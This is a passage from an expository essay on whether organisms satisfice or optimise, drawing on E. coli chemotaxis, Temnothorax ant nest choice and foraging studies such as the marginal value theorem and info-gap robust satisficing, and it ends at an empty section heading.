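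The benefits of resetting may outweigh this drawback when food moves. Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, simulated a bacterium on a ring where peaks of attractant came and went. They compared three responses, each tuned to its surroundings. The first was *E. coli*'s response, which resets exactly. An "inverted" response made the cell tumble more where attractant was plentiful, so that it stayed there. With a "speculator" response, the cell compared current conditions with a long-term average, tumbling when they were better and swimming away when they were worse.

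*E. coli*'s response did best in nearly every setting, and the inverted response did worst. The speculator almost tied with *E. coli* when the peaks were close together and changed slowly. In another test, where two peaks rose and fell in turn, the *E. coli* type closely followed the top of one peak but stayed there as it shrank, until the other was much higher. The speculator moved sooner but wandered more. All three gained less when the attractant changed faster, because the cells had less time to follow the peaks. The speculator's response closely matches measurements from another bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, so different species may have evolved different rules.

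### The best worst case

The usual explanation for resetting in *E. coli*'s response is that it keeps the cell sensitive over a wide range of concentrations. In *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response* (2010), the physicists Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola argue that evolution favoured it mainly because food varies unpredictably in space and time. In *Bacterial chemotaxis as a game against nature* (2009), Vergassola had described the observed response as the one that gives a cell the highest minimum uptake across all patterns of attractant, which game theorists call a maximin strategy.

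In symbols, if U(K, c) is the uptake of a cell with response K in a pattern of attractant c, the maximin strategy is the K that makes the lowest value of U(K, c) as high as possible. Suppose there were only two responses and two kinds of surroundings, with these uptakes:

| | Steady gradient | Shifting patches | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster climbing | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact resetting | 7 | 5 | 5 |

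An agent that maximises expected uptake would choose faster climbing if the chance of a steady gradient was more than one half. An agent that follows the maximin rule would choose exact resetting whatever that chance was. It therefore doesn't need the probabilities that Savage's agent needs, but it still needs a list of the possible surroundings and a way to measure uptake in each.

On this account, *E. coli* behaves like an optimiser of its worst-case uptake, which is compatible with settling for good enough. If a cell in the example needs 4 units to survive, only exact resetting is good enough in both surroundings. If it needs 1 unit, either response is good enough, and if it needs 6, neither is safe. In general, if any response can guarantee a cell what it needs, the maximin response can too, so the maximin response would suit a lineage that had to meet an unpredictable minimum.

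A bacterium inherits one response to a chemical gradient and never compares it with others, so any optimising happened through natural selection over many generations. Selection favours responses that worked in the conditions the cell's ancestors met, which may not have included the worst possible ones. It also does not have to protect every individual. In some bacterial populations, a few cells stay dormant and can survive conditions that kill the rest.

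We cannot tell from the response alone which quantity selection favoured. Clark and Grant (2005), in *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State Behavior*, derived a response that fits the measured one by assuming that cells should both climb quickly and gather where attractant is plentiful. They also assumed exact resetting, so their result does not explain why exact resetting evolved. Godány and colleagues also used a goal other than worst-case performance, scoring each response by how quickly, on average, a cell met enough attractant to divide. *E. coli*'s response still scored best.

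The cell does not reset exactly to serine, which is a problem for the worst-case account if exact resetting is what makes the response safe. The sensing measurements also limit the claim that the response is the best possible. *E. coli* may have the best response for a cell with its noisy receptors, but a cell with less noisy receptors could probably do better.

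## Ant colonies choosing a new nest

Many ants contribute to a colony's choice of nest, whereas a bacterium climbs a gradient alone, using one inherited response. Most of the ants have seen only one site, and none is in charge. Sulis's example is the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis*, which lives in small cliff crevices. These often collapse, and the colony must then find another home while its queen and brood lie exposed. It doesn't know how many sites are within reach or how good they are. With unlimited time it could inspect them all and move to the best, but a longer search leaves the colony exposed for longer.

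### From the first scout to the quorum

After a nest collapses, some workers leave as scouts and search the area, at first at random. A scout that finds a cavity inspects features such as its darkness, height and entrance width. If she accepts it, she goes back and leads one nestmate there, a slow procedure called tandem running. The follower then inspects the site and may start leading others, as *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* explains. Once the number of ants inside reaches a threshold, called the quorum, the scouts stop leading nestmates and start carrying them, along with the brood. Carrying is three times faster than tandem running, according to *Migration control*.

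In Sulis's account, a scout waits before she recruits, and she waits longer if the site is poor. Suppose the quorum is eight ants, and two scouts find nests at the same moment, one good and one poor. The scout at the good nest waits 10 minutes and the other waits 30. Each then brings one new ant every 10 minutes, and every recruit waits and recruits in the same way.

| Minutes since discovery | Ants at the good nest | Ants at the poor nest |
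|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 8 | 3 |

The good nest reaches the quorum after 50 minutes, while the poor one would have needed 90. The colony picks the better site even though no ant has seen both.

### Waiting, or looking elsewhere

When Mallon and colleagues (2001) offered real colonies one nest at a time, scouts in four of six colonies took significantly longer to start recruiting to a poor nest than to a good one. But this delay cannot be the whole explanation, because colonies could still choose a good nest when it was much farther away than a poor one (Franks, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2008, *Can ant colonies choose a far-and-away better nest*). The longer journey should have cancelled out any head start from earlier recruitment.

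*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) proposed that each ant has a fixed standard, which differs between ants. If a nest seems to meet her standard, she accepts it and recruits other ants to it. If not, she forgets it and keeps searching. This is satisficing, with the ant's standard as her aspiration level.

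In the simulation, the ants' standards averaged 5 on an arbitrary scale, with a standard deviation of 1. The poor nest had a quality of 4 and the good one 6, and each inspection included a random error. An average ant had a 76% chance of accepting the good nest on any visit and a 24% chance of accepting the poor one.

Suppose 100 scouts set out and half of them reach each nest first. Of the 50 at the good nest, 38 accept it. Of the 50 at the poor nest, 12 accept it and 38 leave. If those who leave go to the other nest and judge it afresh, about 29 more accept the good nest and three more the poor one. After two visits each, the good nest leads by 67 to 15, and 18 ants are still looking. (The lead would be a little smaller in the full simulation, where an ant that rejects one nest tends to have a high standard for the next.)

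The rule also explains the delays. A scout with only a poor nest to visit would reject it repeatedly and need about four visits on average before accepting it, compared with 1.3 for a good nest, so she would seem to be waiting. If a second nest were available, she would probably find that one instead. The simulated ants showed the delay when the researchers offered the nests separately, but generally not when they offered them together. In a 2009 experiment, nine colonies of real ants chose between a poor nest 30 centimetres away and a good one 120 centimetres away, and their scouts likewise took about as long to start recruiting to either nest.

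Robinson and colleagues then looked for signs that ants compare nests. They glued radio tags to 752 ants in six colonies and gave each colony three equally distant nests, one dark and two bright. These ants prefer dark nests. Twenty ants visited the dark nest, then a bright one, and then made another visit before the colony reached its quorum. If they had been comparing nests, they should have favoured the dark one, but eleven returned to it and nine went to the other bright nest.

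Twenty ants are too few to exclude a moderate preference. Even if ants returned to the better nest 70% of the time, 11 or fewer of the 20 would do so in about one in nine such experiments. Robinson and colleagues also say their data cannot rule out the possibility that each nest an ant sees shifts her standard for the next.

### Doors that prevent comparison

A later experiment prevented individual ants from comparing the two nests. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, fitted each new nest with an automatic door that read the ants' radio tags. An ant that had entered one nest could not enter the other until the colony reached its quorum. Six colonies moved once under this restriction and once with both doors open to every ant. The researchers collected data on 598 ants.

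When the nests were 45 centimetres apart, all three colonies chose the good nest both with and without the restriction. When the nests were 10 centimetres apart, one colony chose the good nest under the restriction but split between the nests without it, and the other two colonies split both times. The median time to a decision was 38 minutes either way.

The restriction probably made little difference to most ants, because only 13 of 115 active ants visited both nests in the unrestricted moves. This is a reason to doubt that colonies depend on ants comparing nests, at least when the choice is this simple. Colonies split partly because the doors made each follower wait seven seconds outside, and when another nest was close by, most followers wandered into it.

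The experiment also provided weak evidence that individual ants have their own standards. Of 38 ants active in both moves, 11 switched or tried to switch between nests in the first move and 11 in the second. If switching were random, about three ants would have done it both times. Six did, and their general level of activity did not explain it. These ants may have had higher standards than the others.

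### Why it helps that ants differ

If every ant had a standard of exactly 5 and made no errors, all of them would accept a nest of quality 6 or 7, so the colony could not tell the two apart. If the only nests available were of quality 3 and 4, every ant would keep searching and the colony would stay in the open. If standards vary as in Robinson's simulation, 98% of ants accept the nest of quality 7 and 84% accept the nest of quality 6. About 16% accept the nest of quality 4 and 2% accept the nest of quality 3, so recruitment can start at the better of two bad sites.

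O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues (2017) looked for this variation in how long ants stayed inside possible nests. Ants stayed longer in sites they preferred, but individuals differed widely. Sulis and Khan (2023), in *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, report that the team's computer simulation produced optimal choices without any ant comparing sites. The same principle seems to work in another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that its colonies preferred the better of two options although each worker could only respond "yes" or "no". More workers have a standard low enough to accept the better option than the worse one, so a majority favours the better one.

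A nest's quality can also change while the colony is deciding. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* describes tests with a nest that alternated between good and poor and another that was always mediocre. Ants gathered faster in the mediocre nest when the changing one was good a quarter of the time, but faster in the changing nest when it was good half the time. They also gathered faster in the changing nest when it was good three quarters of the time, though that difference was small enough to be chance. The number of ants in a nest may therefore act as a rough running average of its quality, which an ant could not learn from a single visit.

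### Weighing several features

A colony may have to choose between a dark nest with a low ceiling and a bright one with a high ceiling. Franks and colleagues (2003) found that colonies appear to weight each feature by its importance and add up the results. This is more demanding than the method of Simon's job-seeker, who set a separate standard for each feature and rejected any job that failed one. Sulis and Khan describe the colonies' strategy as difficult even for humans.

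Suppose darkness is worth five points, a high ceiling three and a narrow entrance one. A dark nest with a low ceiling and a wide entrance scores five and beats a bright nest with a high ceiling and a narrow entrance, which scores four. If darkness were worth only three points, the bright nest would win. Under Simon's rule, by contrast, a colony would reject a nest that was too bright, however high its ceiling.

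*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (Chan, Weinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten small colonies of a related species chose between nests in six pairs that differed in one, two or three features. Colonies chose the expected nest more often when three features differed than when only one did, and they took no longer to decide. But brightness differed in both of the three-feature pairs and in neither of the one-feature pairs, so the ants may have chosen better because of brightness rather than the number of features. In two of the three pairs that differed in brightness, colonies almost always took the darker nest.

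The weights can change with experience. LabOnline's *Ants can change their priorities while househunting* describes a 2013 experiment by Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt in which colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* chose between a nest with a small entrance and a bright interior and one with a large entrance and a dark interior. The colonies then made several moves in which the available nests differed in only one of these features, before facing the original choice again. Of the 26 colonies whose practice nests differed only in their entrances, 10 chose the small entrance before the practice and 17 did afterwards, according to Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*. A colony can therefore learn which feature helps to tell nests apart and adjust its choices.

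*Cavity‐dwelling “acorn ants” nest in aborted red pine cones* (2026) reports trials in which 35 colonies of *Temnothorax ambiguus* could move into hollow acorns or small pine cones. Thirteen chose acorns, 16 chose cones, four used both and two failed to settle. The ants may accept either as good enough, or the two may be equally good homes. The near-even split is consistent with both explanations.

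### Decoys

People and other animals often make an error that psychologists call the decoy effect. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of two evenly matched alternatives but not clearly worse than the other. Adding it tends to make the first alternative look better. For example, a diner who prefers fish to chicken might switch to chicken because a worse chicken dish was added to the menu.

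In 2009, Susan Edwards and Pratt tested whether decoys would change how 26 ant colonies chose between two nests. Nest A was darker, but nest B had a narrower entrance. The decoy for A was as dark as A but had an even wider entrance. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that the decoys did not change the colonies' choices. Edwards and Pratt had expected the decoys to mislead the ants.

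Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested single ants as well as colonies, because a colony's resistance to decoys could mean that the ants themselves are immune. Decoys misled the single ants, but the same options did not mislead their colonies. This is probably because an ant in a colony usually sees only one nest and has nothing to compare it with, while a lone ant has to visit several nests herself.

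Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, used the time taken to choose to test whether lone ants and colonies evaluate nests differently. An agent that compares options directly should take longer with two nests than with one. Lone ants did take longer, while colonies behaved as if they were evaluating the nests in parallel.

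In another experiment, Sasaki and colleagues found that colonies chose better than lone ants when two nests were hard to tell apart, but worse when the difference was obvious. National Geographic's *madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices* attributes the colonies' errors to less effort spent comparing the nests. Once a few ants have recruited others to the worse nest, those recruits bring more, and the mistake can grow. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* likewise describes *Temnothorax* colonies as immune to irrational choice only in some situations.

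### Speed against accuracy

In harsh conditions, such as wind, a colony has less time to choose. Franks, Anna Dornhaus and colleagues found in 2003 that colonies in these conditions moved sooner and chose a worse nest more often. They had lowered their quorum, so scouts started carrying nestmates when fewer ants were inside the new site. The colonies had found all the available nests before they began to move, so they had not missed the better one.

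A lower quorum leads to more mistakes because a good nest found late has less time to catch up. In the waiting-time example, suppose the poor nest is close to home, so a scout finds it 30 minutes before another scout finds the good one. With a quorum of eight, the colony still picks the good nest, which has eight ants 50 minutes after its discovery, when the poor nest has seven. With a quorum of four, the colony decides 20 minutes earlier and picks the poor nest, which has four ants when the good nest has three.

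Lowering the quorum is sensible if 20 more minutes in the open would harm the colony more than living in the worse nest. But it makes the choice less reliable, so the colony may have to move again later.

Colonies also seem to divide their time sensibly between hard and easy choices. If two nests are nearly equal, picking the worse one does little harm, so a rational agent should decide quickly. People tend to take longer over such choices, but *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that colonies do not.

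### Sulis and Khan's simulation

Sulis gives his own taste in ice cream as an example of circular, or intransitive, preferences, the kind that money pumps exploit. He prefers double fudge chocolate to double chocolate, double chocolate to plain chocolate, and plain chocolate to pistachio, because the richer flavour always tastes better. But he prefers pistachio to double fudge chocolate, because the difference in heartburn between those two is too great.

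Sulis and Khan investigated whether intransitive choices in an ant colony could produce what they call Type II contextuality, an effect better known from quantum physics. It occurs when the correlations between choices made in different contexts are too strong for any single set of ordinary probabilities to explain, even after allowing for the direct effect of each context. They used Robinson's threshold model with 10,000 simulated ants. Each run offered one of four distant nests and one of four nearby, poorer nests. Every distant nest appeared with two different nearby ones, for a total of eight pairings.

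To apply the test, count a choice of the distant nest as +1 and a choice of the nearby one as −1. For each distant nest, work out how strongly the ants' choices in its two pairings were correlated. The test value is then

ΔC = S − 2 − D

S is the largest sum of the four correlations after reversing the signs of an odd number of them. D is the total change in the average choice when a different nearby nest replaces the first. The effect is present if ΔC is above zero.

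The published probabilities give an S of about 0.32 and a D of about 1.19, so ΔC was −2.87, well below zero. Even without subtracting D, it would have been −1.68. Sulis and Khan had first tried an idealised model with an infinitely large colony and no noise. In that model, S was 4, the highest possible value, but D was 2, so ΔC was exactly zero.

Sulis and Khan had hoped that a reversal of preference would produce the effect. The only reversal came when the nearby nest had a quality of 4.6 and the distant one 6, and 49% of ants accepted the better nest, which is close to an even split. They attribute the weak correlations mainly to chance in which nest an ant finds first, and think that real colonies may also be too noisy to show the effect. They tested only a few conditions, so the effect might still appear in others.

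An ant's choice depended on whether the nearby nest, which she was likely to find first, met her standard. The quality of the distant nest made almost no difference. When the nearby nest had a quality of 3.1, 79% of ants accepted a distant nest of quality 6.5, and 78% accepted one of quality 5. When the nearby nest had a quality of 4.6, only 50% accepted the distant nest of quality 6.5. The simulation leaves out recruitment and the quorum, which might have corrected some of these choices.

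### Satisficing ants and choosy colonies

An ant that follows the threshold rule satisfices. The colony usually ends up in the better of two nests, as an optimiser would, because better nests satisfy more ants. But it chooses only among the sites that scouts have found, and it stops when one reaches the quorum, even if a better site is still gaining ants. The quorum is also a standard for "good enough", applied to the number of ants rather than directly to the nest.

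Statisticians know the fastest procedure, on average, for choosing between two options from noisy evidence at a given error rate. James Marshall and colleagues argued in 2009 that insect colonies may be able to carry it out, much as groups of neurons in a primate's brain may. Their result requires scouts committed to one site to switch directly to the other, but Robinson's simulated ants never switch after accepting a nest. Sulis and Khan describe another model, in which the best strength of recruitment depends on the number of options, so a colony that always recruited equally strongly could not be optimal for every number.

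A colony's standard also depends on how good its current nest is. Doran and colleagues (2015) found that colonies were more willing to move when they had more to gain. Sulis and Khan describe the extremes: a colony in a good nest would gain little by moving, while any nest would be good enough for a homeless one. This resembles Simon's falling aspiration level, but it can happen without any ant lowering her standard. With the standards in Robinson's simulation, 84% of ants would be dissatisfied with a nest of quality 4 and likely to search, compared with 16% for a nest of quality 6.

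It is harder to say how far colonies fall short of the best choice for survival, because these experiments mostly define the better nest as the kind that ants have preferred before. For example, Chan and colleagues expected their colonies to prefer a high ceiling, but when the nests differed only in height, the colonies favoured the low one. The ants may have made a mistake, or a low ceiling may have suited colonies with no more than 35 workers. Researchers would have to measure how well colonies survive and reproduce in each kind of nest to find out.

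## Foraging animals that must not starve

The amount of food an animal gathers is easier to measure than how well a nest suits an ant colony, so foraging has given biologists the most direct tests of whether animals optimise. Many of these tests concern food that lies in patches, such as berries on bushes. A bird finds less and less as it strips a bush, but it gathers nothing while flying to the next one. In 1976 the American ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when such a forager should leave a patch, a result known as the marginal value theorem.

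### When to leave a patch

Suppose a forager gains g(t) units of food by staying in a patch for t minutes, and then takes T minutes to reach the next patch. Its average rate of gain, including travel, is

R(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

The current yield of the patch, g′(t), falls as the patch empties. While the current yield is above the average rate, another minute in the patch raises the average. Once it is below, another minute lowers the average. The forager therefore does best to leave when the two are equal:

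g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

Setting the derivative of R(t) to zero gives the same condition.

For example, if the gain after t minutes is 10t/(t + 4) and the travel time is 9 minutes, the current yield is 40/(t + 4)². Setting this equal to the average rate, 10t/((t + 4)(t + 9)), gives t² = 36, so the best stay is 6 minutes.

| Stay (minutes) | Food gained | Current yield on leaving | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
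| 3 | 4.3 | 0.82 | 0.357 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.63 | 0.385 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 0.24 | 0.385 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 0.16 | 0.357 |

The forager should leave each patch when its current yield falls to the best average rate the forager can get from the habitat as a whole, which means staying longer in richer patches. This rate works like one of Simon's aspiration levels, but to set it exactly, the forager must know how good the other patches are and how far apart they lie. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* lists knowledge of a patch's profitability among the theorem's assumptions.

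### A flat optimum

Staying 4 or 9 minutes instead of 6 lowers the forager's rate by only about 4% from its best. If 95% of the best rate were enough, it could leave at any time between 3.8 and 9.5 minutes. If it misjudged the average rate and left when the current yield reached 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.4, it would lose about 1%.

A forager could even ignore the travel time between patches. If the journey took 4 minutes, the best stay would be 4 minutes, and if it took 25 minutes, the best stay would be 10. A forager that always stayed 6 minutes would still get about 95% of the best rate in both cases. Some animals seem to use rules this simple. In *Trust your gut*, Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) mention a caddis fly larva that stays in each patch for a constant time and a bumblebee that appears to judge a patch by its last few attempts to find food.

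An optimum this flat makes it hard to tell a satisficer from an optimiser. A 9-minute stay is 50% longer than the theorem predicts, but the bird loses very little by it. The bird may be satisficing, or it may be trying to maximise its rate with slightly wrong information. It is more useful to know whether animals tend to err in the same direction, and whether their stays change with how much food they need, since need does not appear in the theorem.

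### How long animals really stay

*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reviewed tests of the theorem. Animals often behaved roughly as it predicts, for example by staying longer in richer patches, but they usually stayed for a different time than predicted. Nonacs could compare observed and predicted times in 26 studies, and they matched in only three. Animals mostly stayed too long in 19 studies, left too early in two, and erred about equally in both directions in the other two.

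The size of the error varied greatly. In one experiment, 11 of 12 starlings stayed as long as the theorem predicted. Bluegill sunfish stayed between 4% and 157% too long on average, and some fruit flies stayed up to 25 times too long. Individuals in the same study often differed widely too.

If animals were merely careless, they should leave too early about as often as too late. The shape of the curve may partly explain why they tend to stay too long. In the example above, leaving three minutes early reduces the rate to 11% below the best, while leaving three minutes late reduces it to 4% below. An animal unsure of the best time should therefore err towards staying. But this is unlikely to account for the longest stays, which would reduce the rate considerably even on so flat a curve.

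### The dispute over satisficing

In 1992 the ecologist David Ward argued that foraging theory lacked an alternative to optimisation and that satisficing could be one. He pointed out that more food does not always improve an animal's prospects, and that an animal short of time or information may rely on a rule of thumb. One of his examples came from an experiment on the ant *Lasius pallitarsis* by Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill, who disputed his reading of it.

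Researchers fed ant colonies liquid diets of five strengths. Colonies on the full-strength diet did not grow significantly more than colonies on the half-strength diet, so Ward suggested that a colony could satisfice by treating the two alike. Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, replied that the colonies did not treat them alike, because when two patches differed only in the strength of the food, the ants consistently preferred the stronger.

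In another test, ants were more likely to die foraging in the patch with the richer food. The difference in energy between the foods did not predict how much the ants used the risky patch, but the difference in expected colony growth accounted for 82% of the variation. Colonies used both patches equally when the extra growth from the richer food roughly offset the loss of foragers. This is good evidence that the ants were not simply accepting any adequate food.

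Nonacs and Dill also objected that nobody could test satisficing. Every living animal has met its minimum requirements so far, so the claim that animals do enough to survive is true but uninformative. Parents could feed their young at almost any rate and still count as satisficers, provided the young did not starve. Nonacs and Dill argued that a quick rule of thumb may be the best choice for an animal with little time.

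The objection is fair when nobody has specified the standard in advance, but it does not apply to every satisficing model. The threshold rule for house-hunting ants, for example, made predictions about their delays and return visits that experiments could have contradicted. Optimisation has a similar weakness, because a biologist whose first model fails can always propose that the animal maximises something else. Nonacs and Dill regard this as a strength, since each model can be rejected separately. They rejected two models because their ants did not simply maximise energy or minimise deaths, and growth remained as the better explanation.

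### Making sure of enough

In *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior* (2005), Carmel and Ben-Haim tried to supply the testable model that Ward had not. Their forager needs a certain amount of energy. It estimates what it would gain in its present patch and elsewhere, but does not know how wrong these estimates may be or how probable each error is. It chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error and still provide enough energy. This strategy, which Carmel and Ben-Haim call robust satisficing, applies info-gap decision theory, which Ben-Haim developed for choices under severe uncertainty.

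Let a be the estimated yield per minute in the present patch, b the estimated yield elsewhere, L the minutes left for foraging, c the energy cost of moving and G the energy the forager needs. The largest proportional error it can tolerate is

1 − G / (aL) if it stays

1 − (G + c) / (bL) if it moves

Suppose the forager has an hour left. It expects 5 units a minute here and 6 elsewhere, but moving uses up 30 units. It therefore expects 300 units from staying and 330 from moving, so a maximiser would move. The robust satisficer's choice depends on how much it needs.

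| Energy needed | Tolerable error if it stays | Tolerable error if it moves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 64% | Stay |
| 200 | 33% | 36% | Move |

The safer choice changes from staying to moving when the forager needs more than 150 units. Below that, staying is safer because both yields could turn out far lower than expected, and a forager that moved would still lose the 30 units. The model therefore predicts longer stays than Charnov's when the current patch is worse than average, plenty of time remains and the forager needs little.

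Carmel and Ben-Haim found 26 studies that allowed a comparison. Animals stayed longer than Charnov's theorem predicts in 19 of them and about as long as it predicts in four. The other three fitted neither model. This is mostly a new interpretation of old evidence, because 24 of the 26 studies had appeared in Nonacs's review.

The evidence is weaker than the count suggests. Carmel and Ben-Haim could not measure how much energy the animals needed. They inferred that the need was low because some of the animals had unlimited food outside the trials and no study reported a death. But some experimenters had kept their animals at 80–90% of normal weight. Carmel and Ben-Haim also tested only whether animals stayed longer than Charnov predicted, not whether the stays were as long as their own model would predict, so any other reason for lingering would fit the results equally well. In one of the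 19 studies, great tits overstayed by 20–50% in seven experiments but matched Charnov's prediction in five. In the 6-minute example, an overstay of that size would put the rate 1–4% below the best.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich criticised info-gap theory in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), proving that it is a case of the maximin rule, the best-worst-case rule that Vergassola applied to bacteria. Ben-Haim had presented the theory as radically different from all existing ones. In the maximin version, the forager picks an option together with a size of error. Its score is that size if it gets enough food under every error up to that size, and zero otherwise. The highest score it can guarantee equals the robustness that Carmel and Ben-Haim calculate.

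Sniedovich also objects that the method starts from the forager's best estimate and considers larger and larger errors around it. If the estimate is badly wrong, the result may have little bearing on the forager's real situation. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010) concludes that the theory therefore cannot deal with the severe uncertainty for which Ben-Haim intended it. Suppose the forager that needs 100 units stays put, but rivals have nearly emptied its patch, which now yields 1 unit a minute instead of 5. It will get only 60 units and starve, whereas moving might have brought 330. In a related complaint from 2013, quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, Keith Hayes and colleagues said that users of the theory should explain why it would give useful answers in their particular case.

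An animal could follow a maximin rule whether or not the rule is new, so the proof does not count against Carmel and Ben-Haim's account of foraging. The problem of bad estimates is more serious. An animal in familiar surroundings may have roughly correct estimates, but it may also have enough experience to judge how likely different errors are, which would give it less reason to ignore probabilities.

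### Predators and a full stomach

Nonacs explained why foragers stay in a patch for a long time without assuming that they satisfice. Charnov's forager maximises its rate of energy gain, but a real animal must also avoid predators and keep enough energy in reserve. Nonacs simulated a forager that could store up to 50 units of energy. Each patch had 20 hiding places, and 4, 8 or 12 of them held prey at first. A predator lay in wait in some patches, so the longer the forager survived in a patch, the less likely it was that a predator was there. Each move to another patch carried a 5% chance of death.

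Nonacs then computed the strategy that gave the forager the best chance of long-term survival. A forager using it generally stayed in a patch longer than the theorem predicts, because leaving meant giving up a patch that was probably safe. Judged by survival, a forager that followed the theorem did only 21% as well as one that followed the best strategy. When Nonacs made danger constant everywhere and removed the extra risk of travelling, the forager that followed the theorem did 98% as well. A long stay that looks like an error in a model of energy intake may therefore be the best choice for staying alive.

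Hunger matters in both Nonacs's simulation and Carmel and Ben-Haim's robust-satisficing model. In the simulation, a forager with large reserves generally depletes patches further, and in the model, one that needs little is more inclined to stay. In one experiment with blue jays, feeding the birds beforehand made them overstay more. This counts against the simple version of the theorem, in which hunger makes no difference, but it does not favour either alternative over the other.

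An experiment could distinguish Nonacs's account from Carmel and Ben-Haim's model by varying how danger in a patch changes over time. In the first, much of the benefit of staying comes from patches becoming safer with time, whereas the second has no predators. Existing laboratory studies are of limited help because the animals were generally safe, though they may still have shown caution that suited their ancestors.

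### Gambling before nightfall

A small bird in winter must store enough energy by dusk to last the night. Suppose it can choose between a feeding place that always provides 10 units and one that provides 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the amounts at the second place follow a normal distribution, the bird's chances of surviving the night are as follows.

| Energy needed by dusk | Certain 10 | Risky 10 |
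|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 31% |
| 8 | 100% | 69% |

A bird that needs 12 units will certainly die if it takes the safe option, so it should take the risky one, even if that provides only 9 units on average, because it still gives the bird a 23% chance of surviving. A bird that needs 8 units should take the safe option. Biologists call this the energy budget rule, which says that an animal should prefer the variable option when the average is too little to survive on and the constant one when the average is enough.

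A bird that maximised its expected food would be indifferent between the two places in the table. One that maximised its chance of survival would follow the rule. A satisficer that required a 90% chance of survival would also make the safe choice when it needed 8 units. When it needed 12, neither place would meet its standard, so it would have to lower the standard before it could choose.

In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported experiments in which yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, chose between a fixed number of seeds and a number that varied around the same average. The birds tended to prefer the fixed number when they could expect to meet their energy needs, and the varying number when they could not. The experiments seemed to show that animals take risks when they are in danger of starving, and they greatly influenced biology and psychology.

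In 2013, Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed more than three decades of research and found that most studies did not show the predicted switch. The proportion of failures had risen over time, even though journals had probably been more willing to publish successes. Bateson (2002) had already noted that an animal's attitude to risk also depends on what varies and on how many options it has.

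Kacelnik and El Mouden concluded that no one should have expected even the early experiments to work, mainly because the theory implausibly assumed that the birds knew all the probabilities. A bird has to learn them from a limited number of tries. Suppose the variable option gives 0 or 20 seeds with equal probability, and a bird has tried it five times. Its average so far cannot be 10, since the closest possible averages are 8 and 12. The bird therefore has good reason to think that one option is better, even though both average 10 seeds in the long run.

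Kacelnik and El Mouden recommended replacing the assumption that animals know the probabilities with evidence about how they learn and perceive amounts. For example, Weber's law holds that animals tell amounts apart by their ratio, so they can distinguish 2 seeds from 3 more easily than 12 from 13. The weak results make it doubtful that the energy budget rule, however sensible, describes how most animals choose, but they do not show that real birds satisfice.

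### Energy reserves as a memory

An animal may not need to learn the probabilities if its body reflects how well it has been feeding. Higginson and colleagues tested this idea in a model of an animal trying to survive the winter. Food alternates between plentiful and scarce, with each period lasting 100 steps on average. An animal foraging at full effort has a 70% chance of finding food at each step in good periods and a 30% chance in bad ones. Each food item provides 5 or 6 units of energy, and the animal uses 1 unit per step. Foraging harder and carrying more fat both increase the danger from predators.

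One simulated animal used Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that food was currently plentiful, and it had to revise this estimate after every success or failure at finding food. If it started at 50% and found food at full effort, it would raise its estimate to 70%. A second success would raise it to about 84%, before allowing for the possibility that conditions had changed.

Another animal kept no record of its searches and responded only to its energy reserves. At half effort, an animal gains about 0.9 units of energy per step on average when food is plentiful and loses about 0.2 when it is scarce. If an animal is thin, food has probably been scarce, so the animal should forage as though it still is.

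Higginson and colleagues computed the best strategy for each type of animal and compared how many survived 2,000 steps, or about 100 days. With the standard settings, survival differed by only 0.04% between animals that used Bayesian learning and animals that relied on their reserves. The difference stayed below 1% in most other conditions. Even animals that always knew whether food was plentiful usually had a survival advantage of less than 5% over either type.

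Learning had a clear advantage when good and bad periods differed greatly and lasted only about 20 steps, because reserves changed too slowly to track such short periods. When one kind of period was much more common, an animal could do well by ignoring the changes. The best such strategy was somewhat pessimistic, since eating too much in good times did less harm than eating too little in bad ones.

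The simpler strategies could also be more robust. Higginson and colleagues tested animals in surroundings that changed faster or more slowly than their strategies were suited to. Over a range of these mismatches, both the learner and the animal that relied on reserves survived better than the one with perfect knowledge of current conditions. That animal knew whether food was currently plentiful but misjudged how long this would last. The others partly corrected the mistake because their estimates or reserves responded to what actually happened. Learning worked best when conditions changed faster than expected, and relying on reserves worked best when conditions changed more slowly.

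These results show that an animal needs to know very little, but not that it satisfices. The researchers calculated the best possible response to each level of reserves, so the simple strategy was already finely tuned, as natural selection might tune it. Reserves were also an unusually reliable guide to how plentiful food was, because the model animal used the same energy at every step. A real bird might be thin after a cold night even when food is plentiful.

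### Deciding again each day

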